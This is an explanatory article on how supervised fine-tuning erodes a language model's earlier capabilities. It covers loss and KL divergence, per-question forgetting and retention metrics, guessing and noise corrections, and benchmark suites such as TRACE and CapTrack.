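# Preserving a Language Model's Original Capabilities During Supervised Fine-Tuning, and Measuring the Loss

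## What supervised fine-tuning changes and what it is meant to leave alone

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing language model further on example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Companies use it to turn a general model into an assistant, or to fit an assistant to a narrower job such as legal drafting. As a side effect, the model often gets worse at tasks the examples didn't cover. Researchers call this decline, when measured, forgetting.

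A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. The model learns most of its languages, facts and skills at this stage. All later training is called post-training. Besides SFT, it includes preference optimisation, which uses rankings of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), which scores the model's own answers. According to *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026), SFT usually introduces new behaviours, and RL then shifts probability towards the responses that earn higher rewards.

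Fine-tuning can start from a raw pretrained model, but many teams start from a finished assistant that someone else has released. In either case, "the original model" means the model as it was just before the fine-tuning under study.

### The loss, and which tokens pull hardest

Training lowers a number called the loss. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer made of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, write the SFT loss as

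$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the example answer that comes before token $t$. Each token contributes its negative log-probability, so a token that the model already expects adds almost nothing.

Suppose the prompt asks how much carbohydrate a meal contains and the example answer is "About 40 grams". The model would have put a different number in the middle:

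| Target token | Probability $p$ | Loss, $-\ln p$ | Gradient size, $2(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| About | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| grams | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The last column concerns the logits, the raw scores that the model computes for every token in its vocabulary before it produces probabilities. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the example's token and 0 for all others. The gradient determines which way training moves each logit. If the model gave "40" a probability of 0.01 and "30" a probability of 0.95, the update pushes the logit of "40" up with a force of 0.99 and the logit of "30" down with a force of 0.95. Over the whole vocabulary, the sizes of these forces add up to $2(1-p)$, where $p$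 is the predicted probability of the example's token. *GAW-PO* (2026) derives this sum to explain why a few unlikely tokens dominate an update. Here "40" alone supplies 85% of the loss and 62% of the total force on the logits.

The force has a ceiling of 2, however, so it is only about twice as strong on a token with probability 0.01 as on one with probability 0.5. Much of the difference comes from how long the force lasts, since it stays near the ceiling for an improbable token until the token's probability has risen a long way. How far the weights move also depends on how sensitive the logits are to them. Sabbaghi and colleagues describe the imbalance differently, by rewriting SFT as a kind of RL with a reward of $1/p$ for the example answer and zero for any other. An answer with probability 0.01 thus gets a reward of 100, but the model would produce it only once in a hundred tries, so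 the two factors cancel on average.

After computing the gradient, the training program moves the weights a small distance, which depends on the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With a high learning rate or many epochs, the same examples can move the weights further from their original values.

*MixSD* (2026) hypothesises that unlikely tokens also cause the forgetting, because learning them forces weight changes that disrupt earlier behaviour, while the model can learn likely tokens with little change. Diao and colleagues tested a narrower version of this hypothesis. They looked for tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability across possible tokens. At these tokens, the model assigns high probability to a different token. When the researchers left them out of the loss, forgetting nearly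 vanished on their benchmarks, and they conclude that such tokens are its main source. That conclusion is a little hasty, because they also report that leaving these tokens out hampers learning of the new task, and a model that learns less tends to forget less anyway.

### On-policy data, off-policy data and KL divergence

Most of these confident surprises come from text produced outside the model. On-policy data is text sampled from the model as it currently is. Off-policy data comes from another source or from an earlier state of the same model. RL usually generates fresh answers as training proceeds, so its data is on-policy, while SFT on answers from human experts or a stronger model is off-policy. When Diao and colleagues plotted the tokens of both kinds of data by probability and entropy, the SFT data had a cluster of confident surprises that stood out against the model's own output.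 On-policy data can also become off-policy during training. If a team samples ten thousand answers from a model and then trains on them, the data is on-policy only for the first update, because that update changes the model.

Researchers commonly measure how far a model has moved by its KL divergence from the original. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

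It is zero when the distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. Suppose the original model opens half its replies with a greeting and half with the answer itself, and the fine-tuned model opens 1% with a greeting and 99% with the answer. With $P$ for the original and $Q$ for the fine-tuned model, and natural logarithms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.61$$

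$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

The first direction averages over what the original model would write, so it grows large when the fine-tuned model almost never writes something the original often did. The second averages over what the fine-tuned model writes, and it grows large when fine-tuning adds behaviour that the original hardly ever produced. SFT minimizes the first direction, with the training data in place of $P$, because lowering the loss over many examples is the same as lowering the KL divergence from the data to the model.

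Neither 1.61 nor 0.64 reveals whether dropping the greeting did any harm. For that, somebody has to have said what the training was for.

### An original capability depends on an intention

An original capability is something the original model could do that its developers did not intend fine-tuning to change. A change in the length of answers, for example, does not count as a lost capability if the developers intended it.

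In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) define forgetting as systematic drift from the original model that harms its capabilities, default behaviour or reliability. They fine-tuned models from three open-weight families on a mixture of general and legal examples, and they class any drop of more than 20% as catastrophic. One of their measures, verbosity (the length of the answers), fell by 39.3% in the Gemma models and 35.8% in the Llama models, but only 3.4% in the Qwen models.

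Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set out to produce much the same thing. They had models solve each training problem many times, in part after showing them a few terse worked solutions, then fine-tuned the models on the shortest correct attempt. Output shrank by 30% on average over two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.9% on the easier set and rose from 46.4% to 47.4% on the harder one. The fine-tuning was meant to shorten answers while preserving the original capability, which here is accuracy.

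Thede and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that brevity and uniformity may be a loss in open-ended conversation but an advantage where users want concise, standard replies. A team should therefore write down what it wants to keep before it trains, because afterwards it is too easy to redescribe any decline as intended.

Sometimes the prompt itself shows what the training is intended to change. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, to estimate the carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy in a meal from a written description. They updated all the weights, using 40,000 English descriptions, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and ten epochs (1,570 updates at a batch size of 256). Averaged over Qwen3-8B and two other models trained the same way, the mean error fell from 35.3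 to 16.4.

However, the prompt template also required the model to identify input unrelated to food as irrelevant, invent no meal for it and set all four figures to zero. Tang and colleagues tested this by putting prompts from IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether a model followed instructions, into the slot meant for the meal. They report that the original Qwen3-8B recognised 99.6% of these prompts as not being food, while the fine-tuned model recognised 10.7%. Their illustration of the failure shows a fine-tuned model assigning a carbohydrate value to "Hello, world!".

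Nobody intended to remove the behaviour, and the training set is a likely reason it was lost. Every example described a meal, so the condition in the instruction was never met, and the loss was the same whether a model obeyed the instruction or ignored it.

The percentages are somewhat rough. The scoring program counts an answer as an invented estimate if it contains "contribute about" or "contributes about", stock wording from the template. It misses estimates phrased differently, which may make the original model in particular look better than it is, since it had not been trained for ten epochs on the stock phrases. Even so, a fall of 89 points leaves little doubt that the behaviour changed. The test does not show whether the fine-tuned model could still tell a meal from a greeting under a different prompt.

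### From addition tables to a model without a task list

The first reports of the problem concerned models of human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round of the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. Performance fell even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. In a second experiment, a network that learned two lists of paired items together did not have this problem, so the order of training caused the damage, not a lack of capacity. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic interference. Roger Ratcliff found it again in 1990 in networks that modelled recognition memory, and adding hidden units did not fix it.

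The usual explanation is that a network stores many things in the same weights, so an update for one disturbs the rest. Later work on what came to be called catastrophic forgetting mostly kept the design of the addition experiment, in which a network is trained on task A, then on task B, and then tested again on A. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, estimates which weights matter most for the earlier tasks and makes them harder to change.

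In language models, the reported damage varies widely. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, list earlier studies whose results range from a loss of about 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to one of about 10%. Their own survey of almost 30 combinations of model and training found far less forgetting in widely used training pipelines than the earlier literature suggests. Part of the gap may come from the training recipes, since a laboratory experiment that trains a model on one narrow task after another is closer to the addition tables than to commercial practice.

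Part of the difficulty is knowing what to measure. McCloskey and Cohen could test all 17 sums their network had learned, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's abilities. Those abilities came from text that the person doing the fine-tuning has usually never seen, and often from several rounds of post-training that the developer has not disclosed. A benchmark samples only a few of them, so it can miss losses in the rest. In one run that Thede and colleagues report, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a test of factual knowledge and 0.7% on IFEval after legal training, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

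An average can also hide losses within a single test. In a task such as recognising cats, the photographs are roughly interchangeable, so a hit on one makes up for a miss on another. But Harmon and colleagues point out that in a test of facts, knowing one US president does not compensate for forgetting another, so they compare answers item by item.

### Self-generated data and self-knowledge data

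One natural response to this is to train on text to which the model already assigns high probability, and the easiest source is the model itself. Self-generated data is training text sampled from the model to be trained, or from an earlier copy of it. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) includes an example. The problem is to find the sum of the reciprocals of the roots of $5x^2 + 3x + 4$. The human solution starts by calling the roots $a$ and $b$, while the solution by Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta, calls them $r_1$ and $r_2$ and cites Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. Both solutions use the same mathematics to reach $-3/4$, but the human one contains more tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

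Over the whole training set of such problems, the human solutions had an average perplexity of 2.45 for that model, and its own solutions had 1.34. Perplexity is ordinarily the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. The gap was wider on a set of programming problems, with 4.83 for the human solutions and 1.16 for the model's own. To get the model's solutions, Wu and colleagues drew many answers per problem and kept those that agreed with the reference solution. Such selection can change a model's behavior even though the model wrote every sentence. Munkhbat and colleagues relied on this effect when they kept only the shortest correct solutions. It is also one reason why training on a model's own outputs can still do damage.

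Self-knowledge data consists of training examples whose right answer depends on the model itself. For example, a team might ask a model twenty times for the birth year of a minor composer and get the correct year once. The team then writes a training example that answers the question with "I don't know". That answer is honest for this model, but it would be false for a larger model that gives the right year every time.

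Self-generated data is defined by where the text came from, and self-knowledge data by what makes it true. If a person writes the "I don't know" by hand, it is self-knowledge data but not self-generated. Llama's solution to the problem about the roots is self-generated but not self-knowledge data, because it would be correct for any model. Data can be both if the model writes its own statements about what it can answer. Self-knowledge data can also become false during training, because the team took its label from the original model and training changes the model. For example, fine-tuning may make the composer's birth year easier or harder to recall.

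## Counting losses answer by answer

The simplest measure of forgetting is the difference in accuracy between the original and fine-tuned models on the same benchmark questions.

### Averages over whole tasks

Continual learning is the study of models that learn one task after another, and its researchers needed a version of this subtraction for long sequences. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the model on all $T$ tasks each time it finishes one. They write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ just after the model has learned task $i$, and define backward transfer as

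$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Backward transfer compares accuracy on each earlier task at the end of the sequence of tasks with accuracy just after the model learned that task. A negative value means forgetting. In one experiment, a small network learned to read handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Backward transfer was −0.08 when the network saw each task's examples once. When it saw them five times, backward transfer was −0.40, meaning that accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 40 percentage points.

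Chaudhry and colleagues, in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018), measure the fall from the best accuracy the model ever had on a task:

$$\text{forgetting of task } j = \max_{t<T} R_{t,j} - R_{T,j}$$

Suppose accuracy on a task is 60% just after the model learns it, rises to 75% because a later task is related, and ends at 65%. Backward transfer, measured from the first score, is +5 points, but forgetting, measured from the highest score, is 10 points. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (September 2026) still reports the measure based on the highest score. With a single round of fine-tuning there is only one earlier score, so both formulas compare accuracy before and after.

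Both also have the weakness of any average. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argued that a difference in accuracy cannot distinguish forgetting from confusion between similar classes, and proposed tracking each sample instead.

Average accuracy can hide the loss of correct answers. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four other benchmarks with 512 questions each. Averaged over two training runs, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. The model lost about 73 correct answers per run and gained about 74 others.

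### Four outcomes for each question

Harmon and colleagues sort every question by whether the model got it right before training and whether it got it right afterwards. Suppose accuracy on 100 questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 14 answers lost and 4 gained:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

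Their forgetting rate $F$ is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, and their backward-transfer rate $BT$ is the share that went from wrong to right:

$$F = \frac{14}{100} = 14\% \qquad BT = \frac{4}{100} = 4\%$$

Subtracting the gains from the losses gives the 10-point fall in accuracy. Backward transfer here counts only the gains, while the older formula for backward transfer gives the net change.

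Retention is the share of the original model's correct answers that the fine-tuned model still gets right. Here it is 66 out of 80, or 82.5%. In general,

$$\text{Retention} = 1 - \frac{F}{\bar a^{\text{pre}}}$$

where $\bar a^{\text{pre}}$ is accuracy before training. The two measures can give quite different impressions, because $F$ divides by all questions. If the original model had answered only 20 questions correctly and then lost 14 of them, $F$ would still be 14%, but Retention would be 30%. On the other hand, Retention is unreliable when the original model got few questions right. In one of their comparisons, Cho and colleagues leave out any benchmark on which it had fewer than 200 correct answers.

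In another of their experiments, mean accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 1.98 points, but Retention was 89.6%, meaning the model no longer answered correctly about one in ten of the questions it used to get right. Answering "I don't know" to one of those questions also counts as a loss.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

On multiple-choice questions, a model can be right by luck. If a lucky guess before training becomes an unlucky one afterwards, it looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks uniformly at random among the $k$ options. A guess then fails with probability $(k-1)/k$, which makes it possible to estimate the share of lucky guesses, $x$, from the share of wrong answers:

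$$x = \frac{1-\bar a}{k-1}$$

With four options and 80% accuracy, 20% of the answers are wrong, so about 6.7% are lucky guesses. The model knows the remaining 73.3%. This is also the ceiling on forgetting, because a model cannot forget what it did not know:

$$F_{\max} = \frac{k\,\bar a^{\text{pre}} - 1}{k-1} = \frac{4 \times 0.8 - 1}{3} \approx 73.3\%$$

To estimate how much forgetting comes from chance, Harmon and colleagues multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it. They subtract the result from the raw rate and set any negative value to zero:

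$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}) = 0.067 \times 0.30 = 2\%$$

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0) = 14\% - 2\% = 12\%$$

The chance term for backward transfer always has the same value, so adjusted backward transfer is 2%. The ceiling for backward transfer is the share of questions the model knows after training, here 60%. Harmon and colleagues describe adjusted forgetting as a fraction of the items the model genuinely knew, but the formula divides by all items. Dividing adjusted forgetting by the ceiling for forgetting gives the fraction they describe, which is 12/73.3, or about 16%.

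The multiplication assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. It therefore applies the fine-tuned model's average error rate of 30% to questions that the original model guessed correctly. But the original model did not know the answers to those questions. If the model still doesn't know them after training, it guesses again and fails with probability 3/4. Chance forgetting is then $0.067 \times 0.75 = 5\%$, and adjusted forgetting is 9%.

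The error can also go the other way. A model may repeat its earlier guess, and if it always did, chance would cause no forgetting and the true rate would be the full 14%. Depending on how the model guesses, the true rate is between 9% and 14%. The formula is exact for a model that knows nothing, such as the coin-flipping models that Harmon and colleagues use to motivate it. Once a model knows a good part of the material, the adjusted rate is only a rough estimate.

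Another sign that the assumptions are inconsistent is that they give two different estimates of the same drop. Under the guessing model, the share of questions the language model knows fell from 73.3% to 60%, a drop of 13.3 points, but adjusted losses minus adjusted gains come to only 10 points.

The paper's worked example also contains a slip. In the example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and raw forgetting is 10%. In the first version, from October 2025, Harmon and colleagues put adjusted forgetting at "about 6%", but their formula gives 8%. The version in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, still has the 6% figure.

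Models also do not always guess uniformly. Cho and colleagues report a failed pilot run in which they trained a smaller Qwen model on medical questions mixed with replay, here meaning model-generated practice questions on other tasks. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, the number of correct answers fell from 331 to 316 out of 512. Retention was 45.6%, which implies that the model lost 180 correct answers and gained 165. After training, it correctly answered 91% of the questions it had originally missed, but only 46% of those it had originally got right. Fresh random guessing would not produce this pattern. One possible explanation is that the original model favoured a certain kind of option when unsure, such as the first, and training reversed the preference.

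### How much an unchanged model appears to forget

A model's answers can change from one run to the next even without further training, because language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most likely token.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. If a team runs the same model twice, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.8 for every question, 16% of the answers go from right to wrong and another 16% from wrong to right. That is more than the 14% in the worked example. The correction for guessing would remove only 1.3 of the 16 points.

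Accuracy alone does not determine the size of this effect. A model that always solves the same 80% of the questions and never solves the rest has the same accuracy, but none of its answers change. To measure the effect, a team therefore has to run the original model twice and compare the two runs the same way it compares the original with the fine-tuned model.

Subtracting this control from the measured forgetting helps, although it doesn't solve everything. If training lowers the chance of success on a question from $p$ to $q$, expected forgetting is $p(1-q)$, and the control accounts for $p(1-p)$. The difference is

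$$p(1-q) - p(1-p) = p(p-q)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, measured forgetting is 36%, the control is 9%, and the excess is 27%. But the excess is negative for questions where the model improved, so gains can again cancel losses in the average. Sampling every question many times and estimating $p$ and $q$ directly is better if there is enough computing power.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, a study of compressed models. When they repeated an identical evaluation of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions, 1.31% of the scores flipped in either direction. Between 2.4% and 2.8% flipped when they used different serving software, fewer processors or an older type of processor. Such flips occur even at temperature zero because rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations. At a temperature of 0.3, about 20% of the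 scores flipped on MMLU-Pro, a large exam-style benchmark.

By this standard, the changes that Cho and colleagues found are probably not just noise. About 7.2% of the scores flipped, and on three of the four benchmarks, they compared the model's loss on each option instead of sampling an answer. However, some of the 73 lost answers may have been near ties, where even a tiny change in the weights can reverse the order of two options.

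Harmon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes noise a bigger concern. They evaluated each dataset with at least three random seeds and reported means and standard deviations. Averaging over seeds makes the estimates more precise but does not remove the bias, because an unchanged model with $p = 0.8$ would still appear to lose about 16% in every comparison. As a check, they counted only questions on which two runs agreed both before and after training, and the overall trends stayed the same. For the model with $p = 0.8$, this filter would reduce the false loss from 16% to about 5.5%.

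Harmon and colleagues' results also include something close to a repeat-run control, because they suspect that training left INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, largely unchanged. After the correction for guessing, it lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. On mathematics problems without answer options, the figures were 4.0% and 6.1%. This suggests that the noise is modest for a strong model, but a weaker model's answers may vary more between runs. They have released their results for each question, so other researchers could compare the original models' repeated runs.

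### Testing whether a drop in accuracy is real

Kübler and colleagues use a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It leaves out the questions on which the two models agree and compares the number of lost answers, $b$, with the number gained, $c$. If the models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain.

The worked example has 18 flips, and 14 of them are losses. A fair coin gives at least 14 heads in 18 tosses about 1.5% of the time, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A test that wrongly treated 80% and 70% as results from two separate sets of questions would give about 5%. The paired test is more sensitive because both models answer the same easy and hard questions. On 20,282 questions, it detected a drop of only 0.29 points in a compressed Llama model with 70 billion weights.

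Kübler and colleagues suggest adding up the losses and gains across several benchmarks before applying the test. This works best when the damage is widespread. When the damage affects only one benchmark, a test based on the largest standardised drop is more likely to find it. They also recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, since these take time to run and add nothing to the test. However, removing these stable questions would make Retention come out too low.

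McNemar's test can only show that losses outnumber gains, so 73 losses and 74 gains would not give a significant result. Kübler and colleagues accept this limit because flips also occur in models that nobody has changed, and they see no principled way to say how many are too many. In one compressed Llama 3.1 8B, 8.71% of the scores flipped while accuracy rose by 0.04 points, and they have no concerns about its accuracy. Harmon and colleagues worry about such cases because a lawyer or doctor may rely on a model for particular kinds of questions.

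Only 1.31% of the scores flipped when the uncompressed model ran again, so compression did change the model's answers, even though it did not make them worse on average. A team that cares about particular answers can also apply McNemar's test to Retention. The test then compares the original model's second run with the fine-tuned model's run, using only the questions that the original got right in its first run.

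### Losses at different stages of post-training

Harmon and colleagues surveyed almost 30 combinations of model and training, applying these adjusted rates to 12 public benchmarks split into close to 100 subjects. Models already trained as assistants reasoned step by step before answering, while base models also saw a few worked examples that showed the format. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low when it affects less than 10% of the questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. The ranges below cover each model's overall result.

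| Training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

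Many of these models improved on average while losing a fair number of correct answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a base model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning examples, gained correct answers on 15.4% of questions and lost them on 9.3%. Comparing averages would show only a rise of about six points.

Without a repeat-run control, the smaller figures are hard to interpret. In the group with little data, s1.1 7B lost 7.7% and gained 9.1%. Some of this may be noise, because sampling produces flips in both directions. Noise is less likely to explain the result for OpenMath2, an 8-billion-weight model trained on a large set of mathematics problems, which lost 28.8% and gained only 4.2%. The most it could have lost was 54.5%, so it lost more than half of that.

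The highest figures in the last row come from models with narrow training data. Two models trained on programming problems lost 14.9% and 17.7%, while OpenThinker3, trained on a broader mixture, lost 8.4%. Harmon and colleagues conclude that broader data tends to reduce forgetting, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled. Their finding that SFT and reinforcement learning cause similar amounts of forgetting has the same limitation. Merging a fine-tuned model with its original did not reliably reduce forgetting.

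Larger models tended to forget less. Among the Qwen2.5 models, forgetting after instruction tuning fell from 8.5% with 3 billion weights to 6.7% with 32 billion. For the versions specialised in code, it fell from 13.0% to 8.4%.

Some of the losses may reflect changes in how the models answer. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which accounts for the 21.4% in the table, often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Harmon and colleagues note that their measure can count knowledge as lost when the model still has it but the test fails to bring it out.

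The results for separate subjects need similar care. The most striking losses are in Culture, a group of only two tests, one on understanding sports and one on recommending films. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% there to instruction tuning, and DeepSeek's Llama model lost 29.0% to reasoning training.

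## Choosing which abilities to test

A preservation score covers only the abilities that someone thought to test. If a team tests only general knowledge and arithmetic, its score will be the same whether or not the model can still answer in Swahili. Comparing individual answers from before and after fine-tuning would also miss this loss, because the test has no Swahili questions.

### TRACE's three differences

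Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, made an early attempt at breadth. They trained five open-weight assistants on eight tasks in sequence, with 5,000 examples per task. The tasks included judging the stance of Chinese social-media posts, summarising city council meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. Backward transfer covers only the tasks in such a sequence, so it misses damage to whatever the model could do beforehand. Wang and colleagues therefore added the General Ability Delta, the mean change over $M$ general tests:

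$$\Delta R_t^G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(R_{t,i}^G - R_{0,i}^G\right)$$

Here $R_{0,i}^G$ is the original model's score on test $i$, and $R_{t,i}^G$ is its score after $t$ tasks. The Instruction Following Delta and the Safety Delta apply the same formula to other tests. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an assistant from Meta, the general scores were:

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
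| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.56 | 46.43 | −0.13 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.08 | 3.49 | −22.59 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 40.23 | 30.11 | −10.12 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 23.47 | 33.23 | +9.76 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 70.55 | 77.89 | +7.34 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.22 | 76.50 | +0.28 |
| Mean | | | −2.58 |

The mean loss was only 2.58 points, even though the model had almost stopped solving school mathematics problems. The training may have taught it to skip its working, since the example answers in the two arithmetic tasks were bare numbers. Scores on BBH rose after training on the one task whose answers included explanations and fell after training on the others.

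The 13-billion-parameter version lost nearly all of its accuracy on GSM8K, ending at 2.1%. The paper's abstract gives its starting accuracy as 28.8%, but the results table gives 43.1%.

For instruction following and safety, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original's and used the win rates in place of the two formulas. Instruction following declined markedly. GPT-4 rated most pairs of answers to 178 prompts about hateful speech as ties. Wang and colleagues concluded that safety was largely unaffected, but tests of one kind of harm are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

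*Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, adopted all three differences. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) used the same eight tasks and six general tests to study a form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. *SAE-FD* (2026) still uses the eight tasks. But many recent test suites are small. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) checks earlier abilities with five benchmarks, and only IFEval requires the model to write an answer.

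### CapTrack's three groups of abilities

Thede and colleagues compared 13 earlier studies of forgetting and found none that tested style, tool use, conversations of several turns or citations. (The comparison leaves out TRACE.) Their own suite, CapTrack, released in March 2026, sorts abilities into three groups:

| Group | Meaning | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do with an ideal prompt | Knowledge, reasoning, use of supplied text, faithfulness to evidence, robustness to rewording and other languages |
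| WILL | What it does by default | Willingness to answer, amount of information, style |
| HOW | How reliably it carries out instructions | Following constraints, output formats, tool use, several turns, long texts, citations |

CapTrack computes 52 metrics from 28 existing benchmarks, some of which serve several purposes. For example, the original GSM8K problems test mathematics, while versions reworded by another model test robustness. When the prompt also requires JSON, a strict data format, GSM8K tests whether the output is valid.

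All results are relative to the original model:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{score before}}$$

Thede and colleagues classify forgetting by the percentage drop from a model's starting score. A drop of up to 1% counts as no forgetting, 1–5% as minor, 5–10% as moderate, 10–20% as major, and anything larger as catastrophic. A 10-point fall is therefore major from a score of 80 (12.5%) but catastrophic from a score of 40 (25%). They acknowledge that this makes models with high starting scores look more stable.

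The bands are also narrow compared with the noise on some benchmarks. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports three runs of Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, accuracy was 48.0%, 56.6% and 53.5%. The first score is 15.2% lower than the second, which would count as "major" forgetting, although both came from the same model. On the much larger MMLU-Pro, the three runs differed by less than 0.1 points. CapTrack does not include GPQA, and it limits noise by always taking the most likely token and averaging three runs. But a few of its tests are even smaller than GPQA, including one with 100 mathematics problems and another with 80 conversations.

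For 14 of the 52 metrics, a language model acts as judge. To limit its discretion, Thede and colleagues have it make one small decision at a time, such as whether an answer contains a particular claim, and a program then combines the decisions into a score. After comparing ten candidates, they chose GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose scores agreed well with those of stronger judges. Across judges, the drift figures had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, which is small compared with the largest losses but enough to move a result from "none" to "minor". Judges that agree may also share the same errors.

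### Drift after legal and medical training

Thede and colleagues fine-tuned seven assistants: Qwen models with 4, 14 and 80 billion weights, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion. They trained for one epoch on a legal and a medical mixture, each with 60,000 examples, half of them general. They compared SFT, which they call instruction fine-tuning, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference.

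Average drift was −12.66% after instruction fine-tuning and about −2.5% after DPO. The gap remained when both methods used the same number of examples, domain mix, learning rate and batch size.

On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the seven models gained an average of 4.3% from DPO and 2.3% from instruction fine-tuning, so the gap in law does not seem to arise from the models learning less from DPO. The evidence is less clear in medicine, where instruction fine-tuning brought the larger gain for every model on a test of recognising causal claims.

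The averages conceal large differences between model families. After instruction fine-tuning on the legal mixture, drift was as follows:

| Ability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Answering underspecified requests | −17.5% | −54.9% | stable |
| Covering the key points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
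| Verbosity | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Multilingual robustness showed the most severe losses in the CAN group. It fell by as much as 29.4% in the Llama models but hardly changed in the Gemma models. The Qwen models were stable on most other measures but vulnerable on this one. The multilingual score of the 80-billion-weight Qwen model described earlier fell by 16.4% after legal training. A team that tested this model only on MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have reported a slight improvement.

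One ability also poorly predicts another. About two thirds of the pairs of abilities in CapTrack had a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 across models, domains and training methods.

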